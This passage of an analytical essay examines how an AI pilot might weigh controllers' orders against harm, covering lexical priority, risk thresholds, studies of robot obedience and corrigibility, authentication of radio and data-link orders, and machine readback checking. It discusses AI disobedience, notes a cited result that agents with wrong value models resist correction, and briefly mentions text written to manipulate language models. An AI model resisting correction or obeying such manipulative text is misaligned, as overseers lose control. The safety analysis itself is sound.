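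The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters already uses a ranking of this kind, although its order is unusual. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that it has saved 13 pilots since 2014. The system's requirements, in order, are "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". This order splits Asimov's first law in two, placing the duty not to cause harm above the pilot's wishes and the duty to rescue below them. The system can still rescue people because it waits until a human pilot would already have pulled up, by which time it hardly interferes with anything the pilot intended.

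### Why obedience might come first

Controllers depend on aircraft responding predictably. After telling one aircraft to leave 35,000 feet, a controller may send another there. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes the general point with toy models. In them, a robot designed to keep humans capable of reaching their goals commits in advance to responding to commands in a known way, because people plan better when they know how it will react. Obedience also simplifies accountability, because if the aircraft did what the controller said, investigators can start with the recording of the instruction.

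The strongest consideration is that a machine can be confident and wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acting on false sensor readings repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Hobbs and Li use the crashes to argue for transparency, since the crews lacked adequate training or information. An AI pilot that refuses a good order because of a false radar return would make a similar mistake, and the controller might have only seconds to move other aircraft.

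A modern design puts obedience first for similar reasons. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference to a human above keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, caution and the task, in that order. The machine adds up weighted scores for these goals, but deference has such a large weight that the lower goals can never outweigh it. Deference scores +1 if the machine waits for the human's decision and −1 if it does not, so two deferential actions get the same deference score and the machine uses the lower goals to choose between them.

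Nayebi also proves that a machine can defer perfectly and still leave people worse off on average, or benefit them without always deferring. His guarantee of benefit requires, among other things, that the human stop the machine whenever the evidence they have favours stopping. The guarantee applies only on average, so it does not help when the controller does not know about the balloon. An aircraft in flight also has no equivalent of an off switch, since doing nothing means continuing at several hundred knots.

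Most of these arguments for obedience concern how far to trust the aircraft's judgement. They do not show that following an order matters more than the lives it endangers. They support requiring good evidence of danger before the aircraft departs from an order, and perhaps having it ask the controller first. In a minimal model in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a robot that assumes a 10% rate of human error asks for confirmation twice before it obeys. An aircraft told to descend with traffic below has no time to ask twice, so asking works better for a diversion to Valencia than for a change of level.

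### Strict priority fails if applied literally

Strict priority is a ranking in which a lower duty counts only when the higher duties are satisfied. Philosophers call it lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words in the same way and looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the machine-learning version, which is to maximise the first reward and then, subject to that, the second. With harm first, an AI pilot would:

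1. estimate, for each available manoeuvre, the probability that it injures someone;
2. keep only the manoeuvre or manoeuvres with the lowest probability;
3. if more than one remains, choose the one that follows the order.

The AI pilot would almost never reach step 3. Suppose a controller orders a descent through empty sky, and the AI pilot estimates a risk of 3 in a billion for descending and 2 in a billion for staying level. (The risks in this example and those below are invented.) Every manoeuvre changes the risk slightly, so there is no tie for obedience to break, and the AI pilot would stay level. It would disobey nearly every order that was not already the safest option by its own estimate, including orders to leave the gate, because staying parked is safer.

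Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives an example of the same failure. If preserving life has strict priority over relieving headaches, any chance of a fatal accident, however small, rules out driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend. Rawls (1999) had already argued in *A Theory of Justice* that unless the earlier principles in such a ranking set definite requirements that can be fulfilled, the later ones "will never come into play". "Minimise harm" can never be fulfilled, because there is always a little more harm to remove.

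Engineers of self-driving cars use a more flexible ranking called a rulebook, in which each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it. Some rules outrank others, some are equal, and some pairs have no ranking. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an unranked pair. Dubot's rules on predictability and on other traffic would be another such pair. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines one trajectory as at least as good as another if, for every rule that it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. Under this definition, an instruction to descend still would not make descending as good as staying level, because descending violates the harm rule by one part in a billion more and violates no higher-ranked rule less.

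### Thresholds and weights

The usual fix is to set a risk threshold. Any manoeuvre below it counts as safe, and the AI pilot uses the order to choose among the safe manoeuvres. If none is safe, it takes the least dangerous one. Rulebooks for cars already contain similar thresholds. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 driving rules, one of which is broken only when sideways acceleration exceeds 3.0 metres per second squared.

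The main alternative is a weighted sum, which scores harm and disobedience in points on one scale. The aircraft chooses the action with the lowest total. In the table below, the threshold is 1 in 10 million. In the weighted sum, a fatal collision adds 10 million points and disobeying a routine order adds 1. Disobeying the order near the storm adds 10 points, because ten other aircraft would need new instructions.

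| Situation | Risk if it obeys | Risk of the safest alternative | Strict priority | Threshold | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent through empty sky | 3 in a billion | 2 in a billion | Disobeys | Obeys | Obeys (0.03 against 1.02 points) |
| Descent with traffic below | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 million | Disobeys | Disobeys | Disobeys (100,000 against 1.2) |
| Order to hold heading near a storm | 5 in 10 million | 5 in 100 million | Disobeys | Disobeys | Obeys (5 against 10.5) |
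| Smoke on board, two similar runways | 2.0 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 | Disobeys | Disobeys | Disobeys (2,000 against 1,901) |

The two repairs differ in the storm case. Under the weighted sum, enough inconvenience to other people can justify a risk that the threshold forbids. If turning away would endanger the ten aircraft, that danger belongs in the estimate of harm. If it would only delay them, the weighted sum lets punctuality outweigh safety, and an operator that could add points for fuel or missed connections could justify even greater risks. A threshold seems the better choice for an AI pilot.

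The runway case shows a weakness in the threshold. Neither option is safe, so the aircraft chooses the less harmful one and rejects the controller's runway, even though its estimates are probably too imprecise to show which is safer. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative called slack, which sets how much worse than the best option a choice may be. An AI pilot could use both, obeying an instruction if its risk is below the threshold or no more than 20% above that of the safest option. It would then accept the assigned runway but still refuse to descend into traffic.

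Somebody has to choose these numbers. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), a machine-learning paper from outside aviation, observes that people usually find it easier to rank goals than to give them exact weights, but that a ranking with a tolerance still requires a number for the tolerance.

Small risks also add up. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that two actions can each fall below a risk threshold but together exceed it, so that each is permissible but doing both is not. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 flights a day with 50 orders on each, and every order carries the maximum allowed risk of a fatal collision, 1 in 10 million. The fleet would have a fatal collision about every 200 days. If the maximum were 1 in a billion, the interval would be about 55 years. Hobbs and Li give a catastrophic fault rate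 on the order of 1 in a billion as the reliability requirement for civil avionics.

A risk budget for the whole flight would deal with Huemer's problem, but the aircraft might then refuse a late order only because earlier ones had used up the budget, and no controller could foresee that. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) defends strict priorities in risky decisions, and Smith reports that Lee-Stronach would let the threshold vary with the stakes and the time available. That is reasonable for a person, but an aircraft is harder to predict if its threshold changes during a flight. A low, fixed limit for each order is probably more practical.

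### What a robot gains by disobeying

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what a machine gives up by always obeying. In the paper's model, a human supervises a robot and both want the same result. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a car might include speed and comfort. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the human's orders. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The human usually gives good orders, and serious mistakes are rarer than slight ones.

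Two quantities describe the robot in round *n*:

- **Obedience** is the probability that the robot's action is the one ordered: *O*ₙ = P(*a*ₙ = *o*ₙ).
- **Autonomy advantage** is the extra value expected from the robot's action compared with the order: Δₙ = E[*R*(*a*ₙ) − *R*(*o*ₙ)].

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0. To gain anything, it must sometimes disobey.

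Theorem 1 describes the best possible robot, which averages over the weights the human might have, given the orders so far, and picks the best action for that average. Its advantage over a blindly obedient robot is never negative in any round, and is zero in every round only if the two behave identically. Following the order is always one of the robot's options, so picking the best option cannot give a worse expected result than obeying.

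Theorem 2 extends the result to any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights, if that estimate approaches the true weights as it receives more orders. In the long run, the robot's advantage reaches its maximum, the gap in value between perfect orders and the human's actual ones, and the robot obeys only the orders that were the best choice anyway. Under Theorem 3, the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human always gives the best order.

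All this assumes that the robot knows which features matter. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with the wrong list of features. A robot whose list included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have but still gained from its autonomy. A robot whose list omitted something the human cared about disobeyed too much, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. It carries out an order only if some weighting of the features on its list would make that action the best. If the list omits the human's reason for the order, there may be no such weighting, in which case the robot takes a sensible order for a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result, that an agent with a wrong model of the human's values or rationality can resist correction even in a framework designed to make it defer.

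The researchers propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it thinks of them, and records how often its own method would have led it to follow an order it was seeing for the first time. If it uses the researchers' preferred method of estimation, the answer should be nearly always. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the model is incomplete, and the robot should keep obeying. The researchers advise building robots that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that err on the side of obedience for now.

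### From the model to the aircraft

The finding about missing features applies well to AI pilots. An AI pilot's sensors may show the traffic below but not the third aircraft that the controller can see converging at 35,000 feet. If its model has no feature for traffic known only to the controller, the AI pilot can only treat the order to descend as an error. Designers should include such a feature even though the aircraft cannot measure its value.

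The theorems apply less well to aircraft. They assume one human, but an aircraft may hear from a controller, a dispatcher, a remote pilot and a fighter pilot within a minute. They also assume a shared goal. That is roughly true of avoiding collisions, but the dispatcher who wants the aircraft in Valencia is thinking about engineers and a spare crew. The simplified model also treats each round as independent of the last, whereas an aircraft that descends in the wrong place may crash before it receives another order. For the same reason, an AI pilot should not obey its first ten orders blindly in real traffic, though it could take the test in a simulator or while a human pilot flies.

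Milli's robot is also uncertain about what the human wants, whereas the AI pilot knows that the controller wants to avoid a collision but is unsure where the other aircraft are. It can still learn from the order, because a controller who wants 35,000 feet empty may have a reason. In the descent with traffic below, the AI pilot might raise its estimate of the danger of staying level from 2 in 100 million to, say, 1 in 10,000. Staying level would still be much safer than descending to 31,000 feet, where the danger is 1 in 100, but it would no longer pass the threshold. The AI pilot would then have reason to look for a third option, such as telling the controller that it can descend only to 34,000 feet, which would leave 1,000 feet between it and the aircraft below.

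## Checking that an order comes from someone entitled to give it

An order to leave 35,000 feet tells the AI pilot something about hidden traffic only if a controller really sent it. Before weighing an order, the AI pilot has to check three things:

- identity: whether the sender is who it claims to be;
- responsibility: whether that sender is in charge of this aircraft now;
- powers: whether a sender of that kind may give this kind of order.

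An order can fail any one of the three checks (the sender's identity, responsibility for the aircraft and power to give the order) while passing the other two. If a stranger imitates the tower and tells a landing aircraft to go around (abandon the landing and climb away), only the identity is false, because the real tower is in charge of the aircraft and may give that order. If a genuine controller in Reims tells an aircraft that is still with Maastricht to change level, the controller's unit is not yet responsible for that aircraft. A genuine dispatcher who is following the flight can ask for a descent but has no power to clear it.

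The AI pilot can check the sender's powers against the authority table, and it can tell whether the sender is responsible for the flight by keeping a record of which unit the flight is with. The sender's identity is harder to check, and the method depends on the channel.

### Voice radio

Ordinary aviation radio doesn't prove who is speaking, so pilots judge from the frequency and the context. The previous controller told them which frequency to use, so whoever answers there is probably the next controller. Pilots also expect that person to know their call sign and to give orders that fit the aircraft's position and the other traffic they can hear. If an order doesn't fit, they ask the controller to confirm it.

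These habits work better against mistakes than against impostors. ATSB's *Unlawful communications, Melbourne area, Victoria, September to November 2016*, from Australia's transport accident investigators, describes a man who made false broadcasts for about five weeks. On 25 October he gave instructions to landing aircraft three times on the Melbourne tower frequency. The real controller heard him and corrected the instructions immediately. Two days later, the crew of a Boeing 737 about 200 feet above the ground heard "go around". They could see no reason for it, but decided questioning it at that height could add to the confusion, and began to climb. The controller then told them the tower had not sent the instruction and they could still land. They continued the go-around and landed later without incident.

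The crew obeyed a false order, but their decision was sensible. A go-around is a standard manoeuvre that uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, whereas ignoring a real order to go around could mean landing on an occupied runway.

Melbourne's controllers had no local written procedure for impostors, so they improvised. Managers played them recordings of the man's voice. Three minutes after the go-around, staff added a warning to the airport's recorded information broadcast, and fifteen minutes after that they announced that the tower would confirm clearances with light signals if the false transmissions continued. Light signals were a good choice because a person with only a radio cannot imitate them.

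Airservices Australia, the country's civil air traffic control provider, told the ATSB that controllers always assume a broadcast is real, and that a set procedure for hoaxes could create doubt about genuine calls. *Australian police seek hoax air traffic controller* (Creedy, 2016) reports that a pilots' group wanted more protection and called for a way to authenticate controllers. The hoax caller, a former baggage handler, pleaded guilty to three charges, including endangering aircraft and passengers. A judge spared him jail in 2019, according to *Melbourne Airport hoax caller spared jail for fake transmissions to passenger planes* (The New Daily, 2019).

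An AI pilot should not treat a familiar voice as proof of who is speaking, because software can now clone voices. After obeying a doubtful order, it should keep listening, since the real controller may correct the order within seconds, as happened in Melbourne. If it has time, it can ask the controller to confirm a spoken order by data link.

### Data link and the handover between centres

An aircraft has to log on to a control centre before a controller there can send it text messages. The usual sequence is:

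1. The aircraft sends the centre its flight identification, its own address or registration, and its departure and destination airports.
2. The centre's computer compares these details with the flight plan. If they match, the centre opens a connection and becomes the "current data authority", the one unit whose control messages the aircraft's equipment normally accepts.
3. Before the aircraft reaches the boundary, the centre sends it the name of the next centre, which can then open a second connection. That connection stays inactive for now.
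4. At the handover, the first centre tells the crew which frequency to change to and ends its own connection. The second connection becomes active.

A centre cannot take over an aircraft until the current centre has named it, which is a good check of responsibility. An AI pilot should apply the same principle to voice, and change its record of who is in charge only when the current controller hands over the aircraft and the next one answers. It should also compare the new frequency with those published for the next unit on its route, and query any mismatch before leaving the old frequency. A false handover is more dangerous than a false heading, because the AI pilot would then treat every order that followed as authorised.

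The sequence is a weak check of identity because many people can see the flight details in a logon. Each message also carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which reveals accidental damage in transmission. But calculating a checksum requires no secret, so a forger can do it too.

GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from the office that audits the US government for Congress, found that the text applications used by American controllers and pilots are open to interception and spoofing (sending messages under a false identity) because of limits in authentication, encryption and protocol design. In its hypothetical example, an attacker sends fraudulent cancellations of clearances, causing delays or safety problems. It also found that the FAA lacked a defined means of detecting all such radio threats in real time. A US senator called the communications "incredibly insecure",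 according to Claims Journal's *US Aircraft Communications With FAA 'Incredibly Insecure,' Senator Says* (2026).

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature would let the aircraft check who wrote a message and whether anyone had changed it. For the order "descend to 31,000 feet", it would work like this:

1. Well before the flight, the centre's computer generates two related keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone.
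2. The centre sends the public key to a certificate authority, an organisation that both the centre and the aircraft's operator trust. The authority verifies the request and issues a certificate, a file containing the centre's name, its public key and an expiry date. The authority signs this file with its own private key.
3. When the controller sends the order, the computer adds the aircraft's identity, the time and a serial number. It then reduces the whole message to a fixed-length number called a hash. A change to a single digit of the message would almost certainly change the hash.
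4. The computer combines the hash with the private key to make the signature, and sends it with the message and the certificate.
5. The aircraft calculates the hash for itself and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches it.
6. The aircraft checks the certificate, and then the certificate of the authority that signed it, and so on up to an authority whose key the operator loaded before the flight.
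7. The aircraft checks the time and serial number, so that a recording of yesterday's genuine order fails.

Small numbers can illustrate the arithmetic in steps 4 and 5. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key might be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key 7. If the hash is 4, the computer raises it to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The aircraft raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the message so that its hash was 5, the remainder would not match it. Anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real keys run to hundreds of digits.

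A valid signature proves only who sent an order. Reims can validly sign an order while Maastricht still controls the aircraft, so the AI pilot also needs its record of handovers and its authority table.

### ICAO's and Europe's work on certificates

Signatures are useful across borders only if countries accept one another's certificates. ICAO describes a trust framework as the policies, procedures and technical requirements that let organisations share digital information and trust that it is authentic, unaltered and protected. It set up a panel for this work in 2022. Kanada and Lu (2026) reported in January, in *Trust Framework Panel (TFP) Progress Report*, that the panel had approved a common certificate policy for aviation and that ICAO had accepted it for publication. The panel had also moved from one central, international framework to a federation of self-governing ones, which had put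 the manual on how to build them behind schedule. Controller data link was on the list of uses, but the process for setting up a framework was still under discussion.

Europe is further along, though so far only with uses on the ground. EUROCONTROL's common certificate service is meant to give air traffic service providers, airports, airlines, drone operators and others digital "passports", as *European Aviation Common PKI* (Mana, 2021) calls them. *Securing AMHS services with EACP certificates* (Youssouf, April 2026) explains how to use the service for the network that carries flight plans and similar messages between ground units. Computers on this network would prove their identity to each other by signing a random number, so replaying an old recording would fail. They would also sign the messages.

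Youssouf also points out that the computer receiving a message has to know whether the authority has revoked the sender's certificate, perhaps because someone stole the private key. This can be difficult because the message servers may be on a closed network while the lists of revoked certificates are on the internet. EUROCONTROL is studying whether to provide a copy inside the closed network, and meanwhile recommends storing the lists locally. An aircraft would have the same difficulty and a worse connection. A list stored before a ten-hour flight would not include a certificate whose key was stolen in the second hour. Certificates that expire after a day would limit the damage, but the centres would have to renew them reliably.

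### The command link

The command link is easier to protect, because the operator usually controls both ends and can load secret keys into the aircraft and the ground station before the flight. The link needs encryption, which scrambles the commands so that outsiders cannot read them, and an authentication code, which shows that the commands came from someone with the key. The ground station calculates this code from the command, a counter and the secret key. The aircraft repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the codes differ or the counter has not advanced.

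Both ends use the same key, so the code is shorter and quicker to calculate than a signature, which suits a link that carries many commands a second. But an investigator can't tell from the code alone which end produced a message. For the few commands that matter most, such as a diversion, the remote pilot's station could add a signature.

Each aircraft should have its own keys, so that a thief who obtains one set cannot command the whole fleet. The operator should use new keys for every flight. If two ground stations share a flight, the aircraft should accept commands from only one at a time, and the current station should name its successor, as control centres do. Jamming can still cut the aircraft's link, but secure keys prevent it from obeying an unauthorised sender.

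The keys identify a ground station and a login can identify the remote pilot, but neither can show that that pilot is acting freely or has been told the truth.

### Ryanair flight 4978

On 23 May 2021, a Ryanair Boeing 737 flying from Athens to Vilnius entered Belarusian airspace. A controller in Minsk told the crew that there was a bomb on board that could go off over Vilnius, and a minute later recommended landing at Minsk. The crew eventually did so, and during the descent a passenger shouted, "I'm wanted there, they'll kill me". Searches found no bomb, and five passengers were missing when the others reboarded.

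ICAO's *Event Involving Ryanair Flight FR4978 in Belarus Airspace on 23 May 2021* (2022) concluded that the bomb threat was deliberately false. The controller who warned the crew was genuine, and gave the investigators his own recordings. He said that before the aircraft left Athens, the head of the Belarusian air navigation service had brought an unidentified man into the control room. A supervisor then told the controller that a Ryanair aircraft had a bomb on board and should land at Minsk. The first known threat email, to Vilnius airport, was sent more than two hours later. Belarus said Minsk had received one at the same time, but the email provider's records show only one message to Minsk, sent 26 minutes after the controller warned the crew.

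The pilots asked good questions. When they asked where the message had come from, they were told that airport security staff had received an email, which had gone to several airports. When they asked whether their company or airport authorities had recommended landing at Minsk, the controller said it was "our" recommendation. They tried to reach the company, but the frequency in their flight plan belonged to a ground handler in Vilnius whose radio had a range of only 20 to 30 nautical miles. The controller eventually gave them the same frequency.

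The crew then asked for the colour code of the threat. Under the airline's procedures, its operations centre assesses a threat and chooses the code, with red meaning that the threat is credible. The unidentified man said, "Let's make it red." The controller told the crew, "they say code is red", and later explained that he chose "they" to hint that other people were dictating his answers. The crew took the reply as confirmation. Two minutes later they declared an emergency and turned for Minsk.

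The Minsk controller would have passed the checks of identity and responsibility. The previous centre, in Lviv, had handed the aircraft over properly, although on a frequency Minsk had reserved for this flight, so crews on the usual frequency could not hear the exchange. The check of powers would have found a problem. The controller said his rules gave him no right to recommend a landing site, and the colour code was the company's decision. Digital signatures on the messages from Minsk would have been valid, but no check of authority could have shown whether there was a bomb.

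ICAO (2022) announced that its Council had condemned the Belarusian government for an act of unlawful interference. CANSO (2022), which represents the air traffic management industry, expressed concern about the political use of controllers.

An AI pilot should therefore store each factual claim separately from the order that comes with it, and record who is entitled to establish that fact. It would record "Code is red" as a claim from an unnamed source about something that only the operator decides. Signatures could help because they remain verifiable when a message is passed on. If the operations centre signed its threat codes, the aircraft could verify a code relayed by a controller, and it would not treat an unsigned code as the company's.

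The AI pilot also needs a long-range link to its operator. ICAO judged that the aircraft would probably not have gone to Minsk if the crew had reached the company. The company assessed the threat afterwards and decided that it would not have been rated red.

Without that contact, disbelieving the warning would still have put everyone on board at risk. A better response is to take the danger seriously but decide independently what to do about it. The controller told the investigators that Brest, Warsaw and Gomel might also have been suitable, and that only the crew could judge. However, the airline's own manual let air traffic control or the national authorities direct the captain's choice of airport under code red. An AI pilot designed to follow that rule would have the same weakness.

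### When a check fails

The AI pilot can ignore an order that fails a check, query it, or obey it if obeying is harmless. Ignoring it is less safe than it sounds, because most orders that fail will probably be genuine. Suppose, using invented figures, that one data link order in a million is false and that faults leave one genuine order in 10,000 without a valid signature. Out of 100 million orders, about 100 are false and 10,000 are genuine but lack a valid signature. Even if every false order also lacks one, an order without a valid signature is genuine about 99% of the time. Voice radio orders are never signed, so the lack of a signature there is no evidence either way. An order is more likely to be false once there is a warning of an impostor nearby, as there was in Melbourne.

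The better guide is the cost of each mistake, and whether there is time to ask.

| Doubtful order | If it is false and the aircraft obeys | If it is genuine and the aircraft ignores it | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around from 200 feet | Extra fuel and a second approach | Possible collision on the runway | Obey, then query |
| Routine change of cruising level | Possible conflict with traffic | The controller has to repeat it | Query first |
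| Change to an unlisted frequency | Every later order may be false | Some minutes out of contact | Query on the present frequency |
| Divert because of a bomb | The aircraft lands where an enemy wants it | Possible loss of the aircraft | Query controller and operator; prepare to land at an airport of its own choice |
| Command-link message with a wrong code | A stranger controls the aircraft | The ground station has to resend it | Ignore and report |

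An AI pilot should ignore an order outright only if it arrives over the command link without a valid code. The ground station adds a code to every genuine message, so a message without a valid one is either fake or damaged, and the station can resend a damaged message almost at once.

If the AI pilot queries an order, it should use another channel if possible, because an impostor who sent the order may also answer a query on the same channel. If the AI pilot uses a language model to read messages, it also has to guard against text written to manipulate the model.

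Obeying an unverified order because it seems harmless still carries risks. A turn that is safe for this aircraft may upset the controller's plan for others, so the AI pilot must announce what it is doing. An impostor could also give a series of small, harmless orders that together take the aircraft somewhere dangerous. One reasonable limit is to obey a single unverified order when time is short, then accept no more from that sender until someone else has confirmed the sender's identity.

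### An emergency turn without a signature

Suppose controllers have begun to sign their data link messages and send a signed copy of every spoken instruction. A cargo aircraft with an AI pilot is flying at 34,000 feet at night. A fire alarm has just forced the controllers out of their operations room, and the backup room has radios but no signing keys. The usual frequency has been silent for two minutes. Then a voice on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz, gives the aircraft's call sign and the control centre's name and says, "Turn right thirty degrees immediately, opposite traffic, ten miles."

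The AI pilot's sensors show nothing ahead, but there is a military aircraft there whose transponder has failed. The controller can see it only as a plain radar echo.

The AI pilot can't confirm the speaker's identity, because no signed copy of the order arrives and the frequency is not the one it was given. But the speaker names the same centre as the pilot's record, and turning an aircraft away from traffic is well within a controller's powers. The silence on the usual frequency is also consistent with a failure on the ground.

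If both aircraft are flying at 450 knots, they are closing at 15 nautical miles a minute and will meet in 40 seconds. A query and its answer might take 15 seconds. An immediate turn at an ordinary 25-degree bank would put the AI pilot's aircraft about 1.7 nautical miles to the side of its original track by the time the two pass. If the AI pilot asked first, that distance would be about 0.75 nautical miles, and less if the answer came late. If the order is false, the turn adds only a short detour, since the AI pilot's sensors show clear air to the right and there is no high ground at that level.

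The AI pilot therefore turns at once. While turning, it announces the turn on 121.5 MHz and asks the speaker to confirm who they are. It also reports the turn on the usual frequency and to its remote pilot, and asks the remote pilot to telephone the centre.

Thirty seconds after the two aircraft have passed, the same voice tells the AI pilot to descend to 10,000 feet and land at a nearby airfield, without giving a reason. The AI pilot has still seen no sign of the traffic, so it has no evidence that the first order was genuine. The new order is less urgent and would commit the aircraft to much more, so the AI pilot stays at 34,000 feet and replies that it needs confirmation. If the remote pilot reports that the centre has evacuated and that its controllers are working on 121.5 MHz, the AI pilot can treat the voice as the centre's and consider the landing order as it would any other.

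## Making sure the order was understood

An AI pilot can mishear a proper order from the right controller, for example by taking "three one zero" for "three zero zero", and then do the wrong thing. Radio sound is poor, controllers speak fast, and aircraft with similar call signs often share a frequency.

### From sound to action

Suppose a controller says, "Northline 415, after passing RIVER, descend flight level 310." Flight level 310 is 31,000 feet, and RIVER is a named point on the route. Five steps follow:

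1. Speech recognition software turns the sound into words.
2. The AI pilot compares the call sign with its own and with those of the other aircraft on the frequency.
3. It extracts the action (descend), the value (310) and the condition (after passing RIVER), and stores them as a record.
4. It reads the order back.
5. The controller compares the readback with the order and corrects any difference, and the AI pilot reads back the correction.

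The two possible mistakes in step 2 have very different consequences. If the AI pilot misses an order meant for it, the controller notices the missing readback and repeats the order. If it accepts an order meant for Northline 451, it may descend into airspace that the controller thinks is empty. The AI pilot should therefore query a near match instead of accepting it.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong in software. A program could repeat the controller's words while sending a different number to the flight controls. The program should generate the readback from the stored record that the aircraft will fly, so that the controller can hear a mistake made in any earlier step.

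Data link avoids mishearing because it sends the level as digits in a separate field, but an exchange can take tens of seconds. An AI pilot would answer faster than a human crew, but the network and the controller would still add delay. The usual reply, "WILCO" (will comply), also doesn't repeat the order, so it doesn't give a controller who picked the wrong level another chance to notice the mistake. Data link works well for a change of cruising level in a few minutes' time, but voice is better for a turn that must start immediately.

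### Checking readbacks by machine

Busy controllers sometimes miss a wrong readback. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe software that compares each readback with the order and warns of a mismatch. They used transcripts of real exchanges from airports and airspace across China. Wrong readbacks are hard to collect in large numbers, so they made their own by altering correct ones. The test set had 1,140 exchanges, of which 547 were correct readbacks, 268 incorrect, 167 incomplete and 72 non-standard in wording. The other 86 were exchanges without a readback, such as a pilot answering a question.

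A small classifier predicts which of the five types an exchange belongs to. A language model then receives this prediction and four worked examples of each type, identifies the action and values in both messages, and makes the final classification. This method chose the right type 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the classifier alone and about 26% for hand-written matching rules. Most of the gain came from incorrect readbacks, where accuracy rose from 72% to 91%. In one case, the controller assigned heading 330 and the pilot read back "30". The classifier missed the error, probably because the two messages were otherwise alike, but the language model caught it.

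Accuracy was 100% for changes of heading, 95.5% for changes of altitude and about 93% for clearances to take off or line up on the runway. The system scored 91.4% on individual details such as call signs and levels, but got the purpose and every detail right in only 68.9% of messages. Small error rates compound, so if a message has four parts and each is right 91.4% of the time, all four are right only about 70% of the time.

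A warning also has to come early enough to be useful. With a smaller language model, the check took 3.2 seconds on average and accuracy fell to 88%. Deng and colleagues compare this with the one to three seconds before a pilot reads back an order and the 4.7-second average for the pilot's response in ICAO's model. An AI pilot could start to descend almost at once, which would use up the time for correcting a mistake. For a routine change of level, it should probably wait about five seconds after the readback. At 2,000 feet a minute, this would leave the aircraft about 170 feet short of where it would otherwise have been. The AI pilot should not wait if the order contains the word "immediately".

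These results come from artificial errors and from transcripts made by trained controllers, so the monitor could perform worse on raw radio sound. The monitor should use different speech recognition software from the AI pilot's, since otherwise both might make the same mistake and the monitor would miss it.

### One wrong digit and ten missed greetings

A program can score higher on average accuracy and still be more dangerous. If two programs each extract 1,000 items from radio messages, one that misses ten greetings scores 99.0%, while one that gets a single altitude wrong scores 99.9%, even though the wrong altitude could cause a collision.

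Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, propose a score that reflects the consequences of errors. They asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misinterpret each kind of information, and turned the answers into weights. Call signs, altitudes and runways have a weight of 1, headings 0.8, conditions 0.5, frequencies and speeds 0.4, and the name of the next controller 0.2. Words outside the scheme's categories have a weight of 0.

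Weights alone are not enough, because many correct details can still make up for a wrong altitude. The researchers therefore use a geometric score:

score = exp( Σ *w* ln(*ε* + *m*) / Σ *w* )

Here *w* is the weight of a detail, *m* is 1 if the program got it right and 0 if not, and *ε* is 0.00001, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. In effect the details multiply instead of adding up. For the order to Northline 415, the call sign, level and condition have weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, which gives these scores:

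| What the program gets wrong | Plain average | Weighted average | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The condition | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| The level | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Controllers also rated 200 program outputs for acceptability. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with the standard one (0.44).

The researchers tested eight language models on 500 real instructions from American and European traffic. Given only a description of the task, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.74 on the standard measure and 0.54 on the geometric one. It recovered every action and its details in 44% of the instructions. Models often missed conditions, even with help. Four models recovered an average of 19% of them without help, and 54% when the prompt included aviation rules and worked examples. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb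 to flight level 350 after RIVER" differ by only two words, but an AI pilot that drops them may climb into another aircraft. An AI pilot should store a condition as a lock on the action, so that the climb cannot begin until the aircraft has passed RIVER.

Training that puts extra weight on critical details can help. A small model trained this way got 58% of instructions completely right, compared with 40% after ordinary training.

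In another test, models classified 1,000 readbacks as safe or unsafe and rated the danger of any errors. GPT-4o-mini classified 79% correctly and Qwen-plus 78%, but GPT-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases, compared with 5% for Qwen-plus. Both accuracies are unimpressive because 700 of the readbacks contained errors, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 70%. Three small models reached 93% to 95% after training on similar examples. Chang and colleagues chose equal numbers of each error type, and they warn against using the results to estimate error rates in live operations. They also couldn't afford to test every current commercial model, so the best available systems may do better.

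### Sounding right

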